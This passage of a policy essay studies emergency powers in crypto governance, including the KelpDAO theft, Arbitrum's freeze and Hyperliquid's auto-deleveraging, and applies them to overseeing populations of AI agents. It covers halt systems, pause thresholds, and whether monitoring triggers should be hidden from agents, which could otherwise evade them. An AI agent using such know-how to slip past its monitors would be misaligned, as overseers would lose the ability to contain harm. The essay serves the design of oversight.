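Narrow powers may work as well as broad ones. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines 705 attacks on blockchain services and finds that the time to contain them varied with who had authority to act. Narrower interventions, such as freezing one account instead of a whole network, seemed to contain the harm at least as well and were slightly faster at the median. But people may choose a narrow measure when they already understand the problem, so narrowness itself may not explain the speed.

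### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO takes deposits of ether and issues a token, rsETH, that depositors can sell or use as collateral. Its bridge held rsETH tokens on Ethereum to back copies on other networks, and released them when a single verifier confirmed a message requesting their release. On Saturday 18 April 2026 the verifier confirmed a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 of the 116,723 rsETH it held, according to Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026). A second forged message would have released another 40,000, worth about $100 million, but KelpDAO had already frozen the receiving address.

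Within minutes the attacker had spread the tokens across seven addresses. The attacker then deposited 89,567 of them as collateral with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed about $193 million, almost all in ether. Some of the loans were on Ethereum and others on Arbitrum.

| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Time since the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 18 April, 17:35 | |
| Aave begins blocking new loans against rsETH | 18 April, 18:52 | 77 minutes |
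| Arbitrum's Council freezes 30,766 ether | 21 April, 03:26 | 58 hours |
| Arbitrum's non-binding poll ends | 7 May | 19 days |
| Arbitrum's binding vote ends | 28 May | 40 days |
| Earliest date for moving the ether under Arbitrum's rules | 15 June | 58 days |

Accounts of the freeze give different dates. The Council's announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), puts it at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April. That must be a mistake for 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. Eastern time on the 21st. It was already 21 April in UTC when the freeze happened, so the Council probably combined the UTC date with the Eastern time.

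The decision took most of the 58 hours. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* (2026) quotes an investigator who reported the theft publicly about an hour after it happened. Enforcement took seconds, because the Council did it in a single Ethereum transaction that added a function to Arbitrum's software, used it to move the ether to an address that only a vote of the members could unlock, and then removed the function.

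In between, the Council had to find a method that would not affect other users and decide whether to use it. One councillor, Griff Green, described "countless hours of debates" in a post quoted in ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026). Nine of the 12 councillors backed the freeze, the minimum needed to approve it.

This was fast for a collective decision, since an ordinary Arbitrum vote would have taken at least 17 times as long. The delay also did little harm, because the attacker had left the money where it was. The 30,766 ether that the Council froze was worth almost exactly as much as the attacker's loans on Arbitrum. If the attacker had moved the ether elsewhere on the first evening, the Council would have had nothing to freeze.

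The Council could not freeze most of the money, because the attacker held it on Ethereum, where the Council has no authority. MGR Online's *ความหวังริบหรี่!! แฮกเกอร์ Kelp DAO ฟอกเงินเถื่อน 220 ล้านดอลลาร์ เขย่าความเชื่อมั่นระบบความปลอดภัย DeFi* (2026), citing the data company Arkham, reports that the attacker laundered about $220 million within six weeks. Only $1.7 million of the unfrozen money was still traceable. A faster Council could not have prevented this, but one with authority over both networks might have.

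### Was Aave too slow?

Aave's Protocol Guardian, a small group with authority to freeze markets, began blocking new loans against rsETH 77 minutes after the theft, without waiting for a vote, according to *rsETH incident* (2026), Aave's first notice to its members. Arbitrum's Council took more than two days to carry out its freeze, 45 times as long. Robby Greenfield was therefore not quite right when he replied to the Council's announcement that Aave's governance could not adjust its risk settings fast enough, whereas the Council had acted within hours.

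The freeze still came too late. It blocked new loans against rsETH, so the attacker must have borrowed most of the $193 million before it took effect. Meanwhile, other customers were withdrawing their money. Blockchain.News reports that the ether available for withdrawal from Aave fell by 99.8 per cent between 18:00 and 19:00 that evening.

Aave's later measures took much longer. It cut interest rates on borrowed ether in some markets after 21 hours, to keep the loans affordable. Aave says it blocked new loans against ether after 32 hours, although Blockchain.News dates that step a day earlier. On either date, the reserves had already been empty for hours.

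The Aave service providers conclude that the safeguards performed as intended, but they were judging their own work. Their report also estimates that Aave could be left with $124 million to $230 million in loans that nobody would repay. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* (2026) found that deposits had not recovered four months later. Greenfield was therefore right that Aave responded more slowly than the harm spread, but slow voting did not cause the delay.

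One Aave user complained that the guardians "operate on human timelines" and wanted software that could freeze markets by itself. Others proposed limiting how much a new account could borrow in a given period. Such a limit would have slowed the attacker before anyone noticed the theft.

Aave had less than an hour to prevent most of the damage, while Arbitrum turned out to have more than two days. In the 1,000-agent example, where the time budget is 23 minutes, even Aave's 77 minutes would be far too long. Agents could sit on the emergency body and decide in seconds, but they would need to run on different models. Otherwise, a decision that nine agents agreed on would be little more reliable than a single agent's judgment.

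### What the members voted on

On 25 April Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other organisations proposed sending the frozen ether to a fund that would compensate rsETH holders. Aave Labs' *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026) estimated that this would take about 49 days. Members cast 182.18 million votes in favour, 1,740 against and 18.1 million to abstain in the non-binding poll.

On 1 May, while the poll was open, lawyers for people who had won US court judgments against North Korea claimed the ether and served a notice forbidding Arbitrum's members to move it. The judgments totalled about $877 million before interest. The lawyer Charlie Gerstein posted the notice in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*. The lawyers treated the ether as North Korean property because investigators had linked the theft to the country's Lazarus Group. One member replied that a thief does not become the owner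 of stolen goods.

The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that Aave's lawyers also called the link to Lazarus unproven. But the Council had said that it froze the money with help from law enforcement on the attacker's identity, and that identification gave the creditors a reason to claim the money.

On 8 May the court allowed members to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC. According to Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), under the order the restriction would still apply to the ether after the transfer, and Aave could not spend it without the court's permission. *26 May, 2026* (2026), a notice on Arbitrum's forum, gives 28 May as the last day of the binding vote. MGR Online reported soon afterwards that the members had approved the transfer and that a hearing on who owned the ether was still to come.

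The victims did not have to wait for the ruling, because other companies had pledged enough ether to restore the backing for rsETH. By late May, Aave had declared its markets back to normal.

Members voted overwhelmingly to release the ether to the recovery effort, but their only alternative was to leave it frozen, so the result does not show whether they approved of the freeze. Arbitrum would have needed a separate vote on whether the freeze was justified. Members could then have criticized the Council without returning any money to the thief.

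Fear of being sued may also have affected the vote. Aave Labs promised to cover all of the councillors' legal costs from the freeze, without an upper limit, but made no such promise to the voters. One delegate, who votes on behalf of other token holders, abstained from the poll because of the legal risk. The court later ruled that voting for the transfer to Aave LLC would not violate the notice, which reduced that risk for the binding vote.

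### Objections on Arbitrum's forum

Many members welcomed the freeze but worried about what it allowed. One wrote that the Council had no published criteria for using this power, and asked who could request its use and what the Council had to disclose afterwards. The constitution does set a general standard and requires a report. But its example of an emergency is a flaw that threatens the network itself, and Arbitrum was working normally when the Council acted. It is unclear whether stolen money on the network counts as an emergency under this standard.

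Greenfield was mainly concerned that the Council's technical power went far beyond this use. The temporary function let the Council send transactions in another account holder's name without that person's key. The Council removed it immediately, but nine councillors could add it again for any purpose. Another member replied that the Council had stayed within a narrow scope, since it only moved the money to a frozen address and left its release to a vote. However, the Council chose that scope itself, and the software would have let it do more.

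Broad powers can be useful because nobody can list every emergency in advance, and a Council that could only freeze accounts could not repair faulty software. A population could instead separate the two powers, with one threshold for freezing an account and a higher one for changing the software.

A third objection was that the freeze set a precedent for taking property without its holder's consent. Supporters answered that the money was stolen and that waiting for a full vote would have meant losing it. This argument is strong when the theft is undisputed, as it was here. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), by the British law firm Travers Smith, warns that investigators could mistakenly trace stolen money to an innocent person's account, and that the person might then have a claim against whoever took the money.

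Once a court knows that a group has such a power, it may also order the group to use it. Travers Smith describes a 2023 case in which the English High Court ordered the company behind a lending program to exploit a flaw in its own software and retrieve money stolen in an earlier attack.

Some delegates thought the binding vote set no precedent of its own. In *[Constitutional] AIP*, L2BEAT's governance team argued that the court had not forced the members to choose the transfer. Another delegate who supported the transfer still wanted a standing policy for assets the Council freezes.

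The Council used the power again about six months later, freezing 8,426 ether and 74.56 million of Arbitrum's own tokens on 30 October 2026 after thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the Council again changed the software temporarily to move the money without a key. On 5 November Binance asked for the assets back and expected the procedure to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). By early December the binding vote had reached quorum, with 160.6 million votes in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

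The frozen tokens also carry voting rights and amount to half of the 150 million needed for that quorum. Keeping them from a thief protects the vote, but the Council could use the same power to remove a legitimate opponent's votes just before members review its actions.

### When attackers deceive the emergency body

An emergency body can also give attackers a way in, as Beanstalk's one-day vote did. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the Kelp theft, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. According to Travers Smith, they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to build trust. They then obtained approvals that, like a blank cheque, Drift's Security Council had signed in advance.

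The attackers used those approvals to make Drift accept a worthless token as collateral, remove withdrawal limits and empty the accounts in 12 minutes. Drift had no waiting period in which anyone could have objected.

Arbitrum's Council can also act without a waiting period, and a delay would defeat its purpose. A safer arrangement would let an emergency body stop or freeze things immediately but make it wait before paying out money or relaxing a limit. Attackers who deceived the body could still cause a harmful halt, but they would need another way to steal anything.

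### Limits from political theory

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) analyses the Roman dictatorship as a model for how a republic can grant emergency powers and get them back. The Senate judged that there was an emergency and asked the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, to name a dictator. The dictator could suspend ordinary legal protections for up to six months, but only to restore the existing order, not to replace it. Those who declared the emergency did not receive the extra power, so they had less reason to exaggerate the danger.

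*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, focuses mainly on how emergencies end. Ackerman would let a government act alone for a week or two while the legislature meets. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80, so a smaller and smaller minority could end the special powers as the danger becomes less immediate.

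| | Rome | Ackerman's proposal | Arbitrum's freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first declares the emergency | The Senate | The government | The Council |
| Who uses the power | A dictator | The government | The Council |
| Time limit | Six months | One or two weeks, then two months per renewal | None |
| If nobody votes to continue | The power ends | The power ends | The freeze continues |

Arbitrum's arrangement has safeguards that Rome's lacked. Arbitrum's members elect the Council, nine people must agree, and anyone can inspect the transaction. But the Council decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and its measures have no end date. A separate panel could make that judgment, as the Senate did. In the Kelp case it could have done so quickly, because the theft was public within about an hour.

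An automatic end date on the ether freeze would have returned the money to the thief. Ackerman's rule better suits temporary restrictions, such as suspending an agent. A population could let its emergency body suspend agents for an hour, then require a simple majority for the first extension and a larger majority for each extension after that. Each period would need to be long enough for members to vote, or every suspension would lapse.

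Suspended agents complicate votes to extend emergency powers. If they keep their votes and make up more than a fifth of the population, they can block any extension that needs 80 per cent. If they lose their votes, the emergency body can influence the result by choosing whom to suspend. One solution is to let owners vote in place of their suspended agents, but this would not help much if an owner is asleep or planned the attack.

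### A halt inside one company

A company can stop its own agents without any of these procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a running job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the 1,000-agent example, that would leave more than 22 of the 23 minutes to notice the cascade and decide to act.

The 35 seconds cover only enforcement. Arbitrum's Council was about as fast at that stage, since its whole operation fitted into one Ethereum transaction. A company can decide faster because it can authorise one person on duty to give the order, without first having to persuade nine people or explain itself to thousands of token holders. Detection can still be slow, as it was in the attack on Hugging Face.

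OpenAI's authority comes from owning the systems, so it covers only those systems. A halt order would stop its own agents, including any that were harming outsiders, but not another company's agents that had adopted the same plan. It also could not recover data the agents had already sent elsewhere. Hugging Face could lock the attacking agents out of its own servers, but it had no right to order a halt at OpenAI and no vote on when the agents could start again.

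## Which decisions can be fixed in advance

OpenAI can halt its own agents within seconds because it needs nobody else's agreement. A population of agents with many owners can act that fast only if its members have already agreed on what the software may do. Whether they should agree to a measure in advance depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how much they would lose by waiting.

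### The cost of acting wrongly and the cost of waiting

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. If the software acts on a false alarm, honest members lose an amount C. If it waits for a collective decision during a real cascade, members lose an amount L that immediate action would have saved. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of waiting is p × L, so the software should act when

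p > C / (C + L).

In a hypothetical marketplace, an alarm flags 100 purchasing agents. Pausing them for an hour to investigate costs their owners $20,000 if the agents are harmless. If they are spreading a fraud and are not paused, thieves will take another $1,000,000 before the members can vote. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 20,000 / 1,020,000, or about 2 per cent, so it is justified even with 49 false alarms for every real one.

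Expelling the same agents would cost $200,000 if they were harmless, because their owners would lose regular customers and have to start again elsewhere. Once the pause is in place, the thieves can take little more, so expelling the agents immediately rather than after a vote saves perhaps $10,000. The threshold is then 200,000 / 210,000, or about 95 per cent. Without the pause, immediate expulsion would have saved the $1,000,000, and the threshold would have been only 17 per cent. A cheap, reversible pause therefore removes most of the reason to automate harsher measures.

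Software will seldom provide 95 per cent certainty, because real cascades are rare. A detector might catch every cascade but also give a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless checks. If a cascade is under way at one check in 10,000, there are about ten false alarms for each real one, and p is about 9 per cent. That justifies a pause but not an expulsion. To reach 95 per cent, investigators would need further evidence that is about 200 times as likely if the agents are harmful as if they are harmless.

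These inputs are estimates, and L depends on how fast the members can decide. If a quicker vote cut L to $180,000, the threshold for a pause would rise to 10 per cent. A pause that delayed a hospital's oxygen could cause a greater loss than the fraud, which would put the threshold above 50 per cent.

The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. The owners of the paused agents bear C so that other members can avoid L, which is a good reason to compensate those owners.

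### What to automate, delegate or vote on

The same comparison can sort the other measures a population might use. "Delegate" here means giving the decision to an emergency body or arbitrators.

| Decision | Can software measure the trigger? | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of an error | Need for judgement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Yes, from message or payment rates | Yes, at once | Low | Little | Automate |
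| Pause | Often, from a sudden change in activity | Mostly, but missed deadlines stay missed | Moderate, and rising by the hour | Little to start it, more to end it | Automate the start, delegate the end |
| Isolate | Partly, from contact with a known source of harm | Mostly | Moderate, for a few agents | Some, to decide who belongs in the group | Automate for known patterns, otherwise delegate |
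| Freeze a deposit | Yes, from an open claim | Yes | Low, unless the owner needs the money | Little | Automate |
| Confiscate a deposit | Only for breaches that software can verify | Only by repaying it | High for one owner | Much, about fault | Delegate to arbitrators |
| Expel | Rarely | In name, but customers may not return | High | Much | Vote, after a hearing |
| Change a rule | No | By a later vote, but not its effects until then | High for everyone | Most of all | Vote |

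Freezing a deposit and confiscating it may rely on the same evidence, but only the freeze is urgent. Once the owner cannot withdraw the money, waiting for a ruling does the victims very little harm, so L is close to zero and the threshold for immediate confiscation is close to 100 per cent.

Tomašev and colleagues would automate more than this. When an agent breaches trust, their design may revoke its identity credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its history for investigation without waiting for a person. The agent then automatically forfeits the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. The freeze fits the table well. Revoking credentials amounts to expulsion unless it is temporary, and there is no benefit to making the forfeiture fast. The forfeiture also depends on an AI judge, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that attackers may try to manipulate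 such judges.

Even a pause is a poor candidate for automation if the software can't monitor or control what matters. In their design for banks, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues expect containment to work only if every important action passes through a point where software can block it, the software can measure the collective limit, and the response arrives before serious harm. They say a bank should narrow or reject the design where these conditions fail, or where containment itself does unacceptable harm. A marketplace whose agents can also pay each other elsewhere would fail the first condition.

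### How far prior consent goes

Members may feel that an automatic pause needs no further justification if they voted for it beforehand. The usual model for this is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster analysed such self-binding as a rational response to one's own future weakness. Ulysses knew the danger, chose the restraint and was the person restrained.

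Elster later doubted that politics works this way. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that the people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as their opponents or future majorities. A population's emergency rules may do the same. If buyers outnumber sellers in a marketplace, they could approve a rule that pauses only sellers. Prior consent carries more weight when the rule was as likely to stop those who approved it as anyone else.

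Consent given in advance weakens as the membership changes. If 5 per cent of members leave each month and are replaced, half of the original voters will be gone in just over a year. The newcomers accepted the rule by joining, but that means little if they had nowhere else to trade, or if an agent accepted the terms without its owner's knowledge. A population can partly address this by giving clear notice on entry, letting members leave without a penalty, and making each emergency rule lapse unless members renew it. Similarly, in Chandra and colleagues' design, an agent's permission to run expires after each period and people must authorise it again.

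Consent to a rule doesn't clearly extend to situations its authors never considered. Members who approved a pause to stop a payment fraud may not have meant it to apply when a popular supplier goes bankrupt and thousands of agents correctly rush to replace it. A rule can state a measure's purpose, how many agents it may stop and how often the software may use it. Outside those limits, the software could use a milder measure, such as a throttle, and call the emergency body.

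Repeated pauses can also exceed what members agreed to. At $20,000 an hour, ten consecutive pauses cost harmless agents as much as wrongful expulsion, although nobody has voted to expel them. The same alarm also becomes a weaker reason to pause with every hour in which investigators find nothing. Suppose that, if the fraud is real, they have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof each hour. Starting from 9 per cent, p falls to about 5 per cent after one fruitless hour, 2.4 per cent after two and 1.2 per cent after three. The pause should end after the third hour because p is then below the 2 per cent threshold.

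Each renewal should therefore require fresh evidence as well as the larger majorities Ackerman proposed. The limit should also apply to an agent's total paused time in a month, because otherwise an operator could let one pause expire and start another a minute later.

### Public rules and hidden triggers

Members can hardly consent to a rule they have not seen, but agents that know a threshold can evade it. Reid and colleagues say that the trigger conditions for automatic stops that protect a shared resource must be hidden from participants. Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the triggers, and would withhold details of the monitoring and oversight systems from every agent in the market.

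The people bound by a rule have a strong claim to know it. If the trigger for a stop is secret, the stop is hard to check or contest, and honest owners can't design their agents to avoid it. Showing the trigger to owners but not to their agents would solve little, because an owner who wanted to cheat could tell the agents.

Much of this conflict concerns the exact threshold, which the marketplace can keep secret while publishing what its software measures, what happens when the measurement is too high, how long a pause lasts and how to appeal. It might announce that the limit on payments lies between 100 and 200 an hour and draw a new secret limit from that range every day. An agent that makes fewer than 100 payments an hour never exceeds the limit. One that makes 120 has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding it on any given day, and an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten days.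 A thief who needs only one day might accept that risk, so the bottom of the range has to be low enough that an agent just below it can do little harm.

Disclosing the limit later would let members check that the operator did not choose it to suit itself. Before each day begins, the operator combines the secret limit with a long random number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two. After the day ends, it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. Without the random number, an agent could discover the limit by computing the fingerprint of every value from 100 to 200. Old limits reveal little about future ones if the operator keeps drawing new ones.

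This is a reasonable compromise for a short pause, because an owner caught by surprise loses little and soon learns why. It is much harder to defend for confiscation or expulsion, where owners would suffer lasting losses for exceeding a limit nobody had told them about. Those decisions can wait for a hearing, so there is no need to hide the standard the arbitrators will apply.

### The position closures of October 2025

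A published rule can still lead to bitter disputes, as traders on crypto exchanges found on 10 October 2025. Many of them held perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date that gain or lose value with the price of a cryptocurrency. Traders can take positions much larger than the money they put down. If a trader loses more than they put down before the exchange can sell the position, there is not enough money to pay the traders on the winning side. An insurance fund covers small shortfalls. For larger ones, exchanges use auto-deleveraging, in which software closes the positions of traders who are making a profit.

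The rule in Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* ranks profitable traders by

(current price / entry price) × (position size / account value)

and closes positions from the top of the list. People with no open positions never share in the losses. The exchange BitMEX introduced a similar ranking by 2016. According to Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, exchanges that rank traders this way now handle well over 95 per cent of trading in perpetual futures, so experienced traders had good reason to know about it.

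White recounts in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that the crash followed a 4:50 p.m. post by President Trump about higher tariffs on China. Blockworks put the forced closures across all exchanges at $19.2 billion, the most on record. Chitra found that auto-deleveraging on Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes.

There was a good case for acting automatically. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a commitment device, because if an exchange stopped to discuss who should bear the losses, customers could withdraw their money before it decided. Traditional clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers of futures, can share out losses by hand and settle disputes in court, but crypto exchanges trade around the clock with customers whose names they may not know.

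Many traders were still furious. According to ForkLog, the crypto entrepreneur Gleb Kostarev said that some small traders with profitable bets on falling prices had ended up with nothing. He saw this as the standard working of such exchanges, not as fraud. Blockworks relayed a complaint that even somebody with a position only 1.2 times their own money could lose all of it. Traders who were hedging had a particular grievance, because they lost their protection. Somebody who owns $1 million of a coin and has an equal bet against it is protected if the price falls. If the exchange closes the bet and the price drops another 10 per cent, they lose $100,000. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a commentary by the law firm Seward & Kissel, notes that losing the hedge can then force the sale of the rest of the portfolio.

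Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, replied that the rule exists to benefit traders, not the platform, as Tikta reported in the newsletter Unchained Daily.

The size of the unnecessary losses was also disputed. According to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*, Chitra estimated in December 2025 that winning traders had lost about $653 million more than necessary. Critics objected that traders don't lose all the money in a position when it is closed. In *Autodeleveraging, Hyperliquid, and the $653m Debate*, thogiti (2025) gives the example of a trader with $1,500 of their own money in a $3,000 position. The exchange closes the whole position to cover half of a $1,500 shortfall, which costs the trader $750. Chitra's revised paper puts the excess loss of profits at $45.0 million to $51.7 million and gives $653.6 million as the value of the positions closed.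 Chitra and colleagues calculate that the best alternative they tested would have reduced the excess to $3 million.

A later comparison suggests that the rule could have been fairer and safer. Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, reconstructed closures in 18 of Hyperliquid's markets and calculated what other rules would have done. The exchange reduced 12,378 positions in their sample, closing 12,333 of them completely, and left all others untouched. The alternative rules remove the same total from each market but divide it differently.

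| Rule | Share of reductions borne by the hardest-hit 10% of positions | Remaining positions short of required funds within 24 hours | Uncovered losses at peak prices, above the safest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual closures | 65.5% | 1.18% | $1.10 million |
| Cut the most leveraged positions to a common level | 54.9% | 0.54% | None |
| Compromise between that and equal percentages | 32.8% | 0.56% | $0.16 million |
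| Same percentage from everybody | 10.0% | 1.40% | $1.32 million |

The compromise spreads the burden more evenly than Hyperliquid's rule and leaves the exchange at less risk. These results come from a replay of one day that covers only the first large batch of closures in each market and assumes that traders did nothing with their remaining positions. But if other rules could have kept the exchange solvent with less harm, it is hard to defend the actual outcome as necessary.

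Traders can also manipulate the exchange's formula. Suppose a trader's coins have doubled in price since they bought them, and they have a $200,000 position and $100,000 in the account. Their score is 2 × 2 = 4. If they sell and immediately buy back at the current price, the entry price resets and the score falls to 1 × 2 = 2, although the position is no safer. Schlegel and Mamageishvili show that only a rule that ignores entry prices can prevent this. Designers can therefore make some triggers public without inviting manipulation, if they measure something that an agent cannot change without also reducing the danger.

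Exchanges had also designed auto-deleveraging for a single use in an emergency. On 10 October Hyperliquid's software used it about 16 times by Chitra and colleagues' count, and more than 40 times by Chitra's own. Traders who read the short public description could not have worked out how repeated use would affect them. They also could not fully check afterwards that the software had followed the rule because, as thogiti points out, the code was not public. Researchers at the security firm OtterSec later had to reconstruct how the system worked, in *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*.

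Prior notice gave the exchange a reasonable claim to close some traders' positions in an emergency, but did much less to justify its choice of which traders. The exchange, not the traders, wrote the rule, and they accepted it by trading there. Another exchange, Hypercall, acknowledges how little such acceptance covers. Its help page, *Auto Deleveraging*, warns that the process can close a position "without your consent, at a price you did not choose".

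An exchange could separate the urgent decision from the one about fairness. It could close positions at once, hold back a small part of every winner's profit for a day, and use the money to compensate traders who had borne more than their share. But customers would be unable to withdraw some of their money just when they were most worried about it.

### What a review must include

A marketplace for agents can make most of the decisions in a review before any alarm is raised. For data leaks, Reid and colleagues recommend that all participants agree on a joint response plan in advance.

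Every automatic measure needs an expiry time, so that an operator who does nothing cannot keep an agent stopped. When a pause expires, the agent should start work again. A freeze on stolen money, like Arbitrum's, can't simply lapse, so when its deadline passes, the case should go to an arbitrator, who must either order the money's release or give reasons for keeping the freeze.

The affected owners should receive reasons straight away, including at least which rule the software applied, what it measured, which of their agents it stopped and when the stop ends. The exact threshold can follow later if it is secret. The rulebook in de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues' design would help reviewers. It lists thresholds, exceptions, the people responsible, the evidence required and the procedure for amendments. Because it keeps every version, an operator can't rewrite a rule after a mistake and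 claim it was always that way.

An appeal should go to somebody who neither wrote the rule nor ordered the measure. If a pause lasts one hour, a full hearing would come too late, so a reviewer needs to make a first check within that hour. The operator should have to show why the pause must continue, since the software may have stopped the agent on a probability of only a few per cent. A slower hearing can then deal with compensation and any lasting penalty.

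With ten false alarms for every real one, wrongful pauses cost $200,000 for each cascade stopped, while stopping the cascade saves $1,000,000. The marketplace's members could repay every harmless owner in full from a common fund and still be $800,000 better off per cascade. Paying compensation also gives members a reason to improve a detector that raises too many false alarms. The fund should pay only for losses that owners can prove, and nothing to owners who set off an alarm on purpose, because otherwise false alarms would become a source of income.

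Operators also need some protection, because their legal position after a halt is unclear. Chandra and colleagues propose limiting the liability of companies whose agents stay within what people have authorised. Members could agree on a similar limit for operators that follow the emergency rules and have the common fund pay for honest mistakes, but this would not stop outsiders from suing.

Restarting agents should require stronger evidence of safety than keeping them running. In Chandra and colleagues' design, an agent needs more net support to start than to continue. With a single threshold, it could switch on and off repeatedly as support hovered around that level. A marketplace could pause its agents when it estimates that 5 per cent are affected, and restart them only when the estimate has fallen below 1 per cent and somebody has identified the cause.

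It should also keep the rate limits on for a while. If ten of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example are still affected at the restart, limits that halve the adoption rate extend the time budget from 11.5 minutes to about 31, which leaves more time to notice the relapse and pause the agents again.
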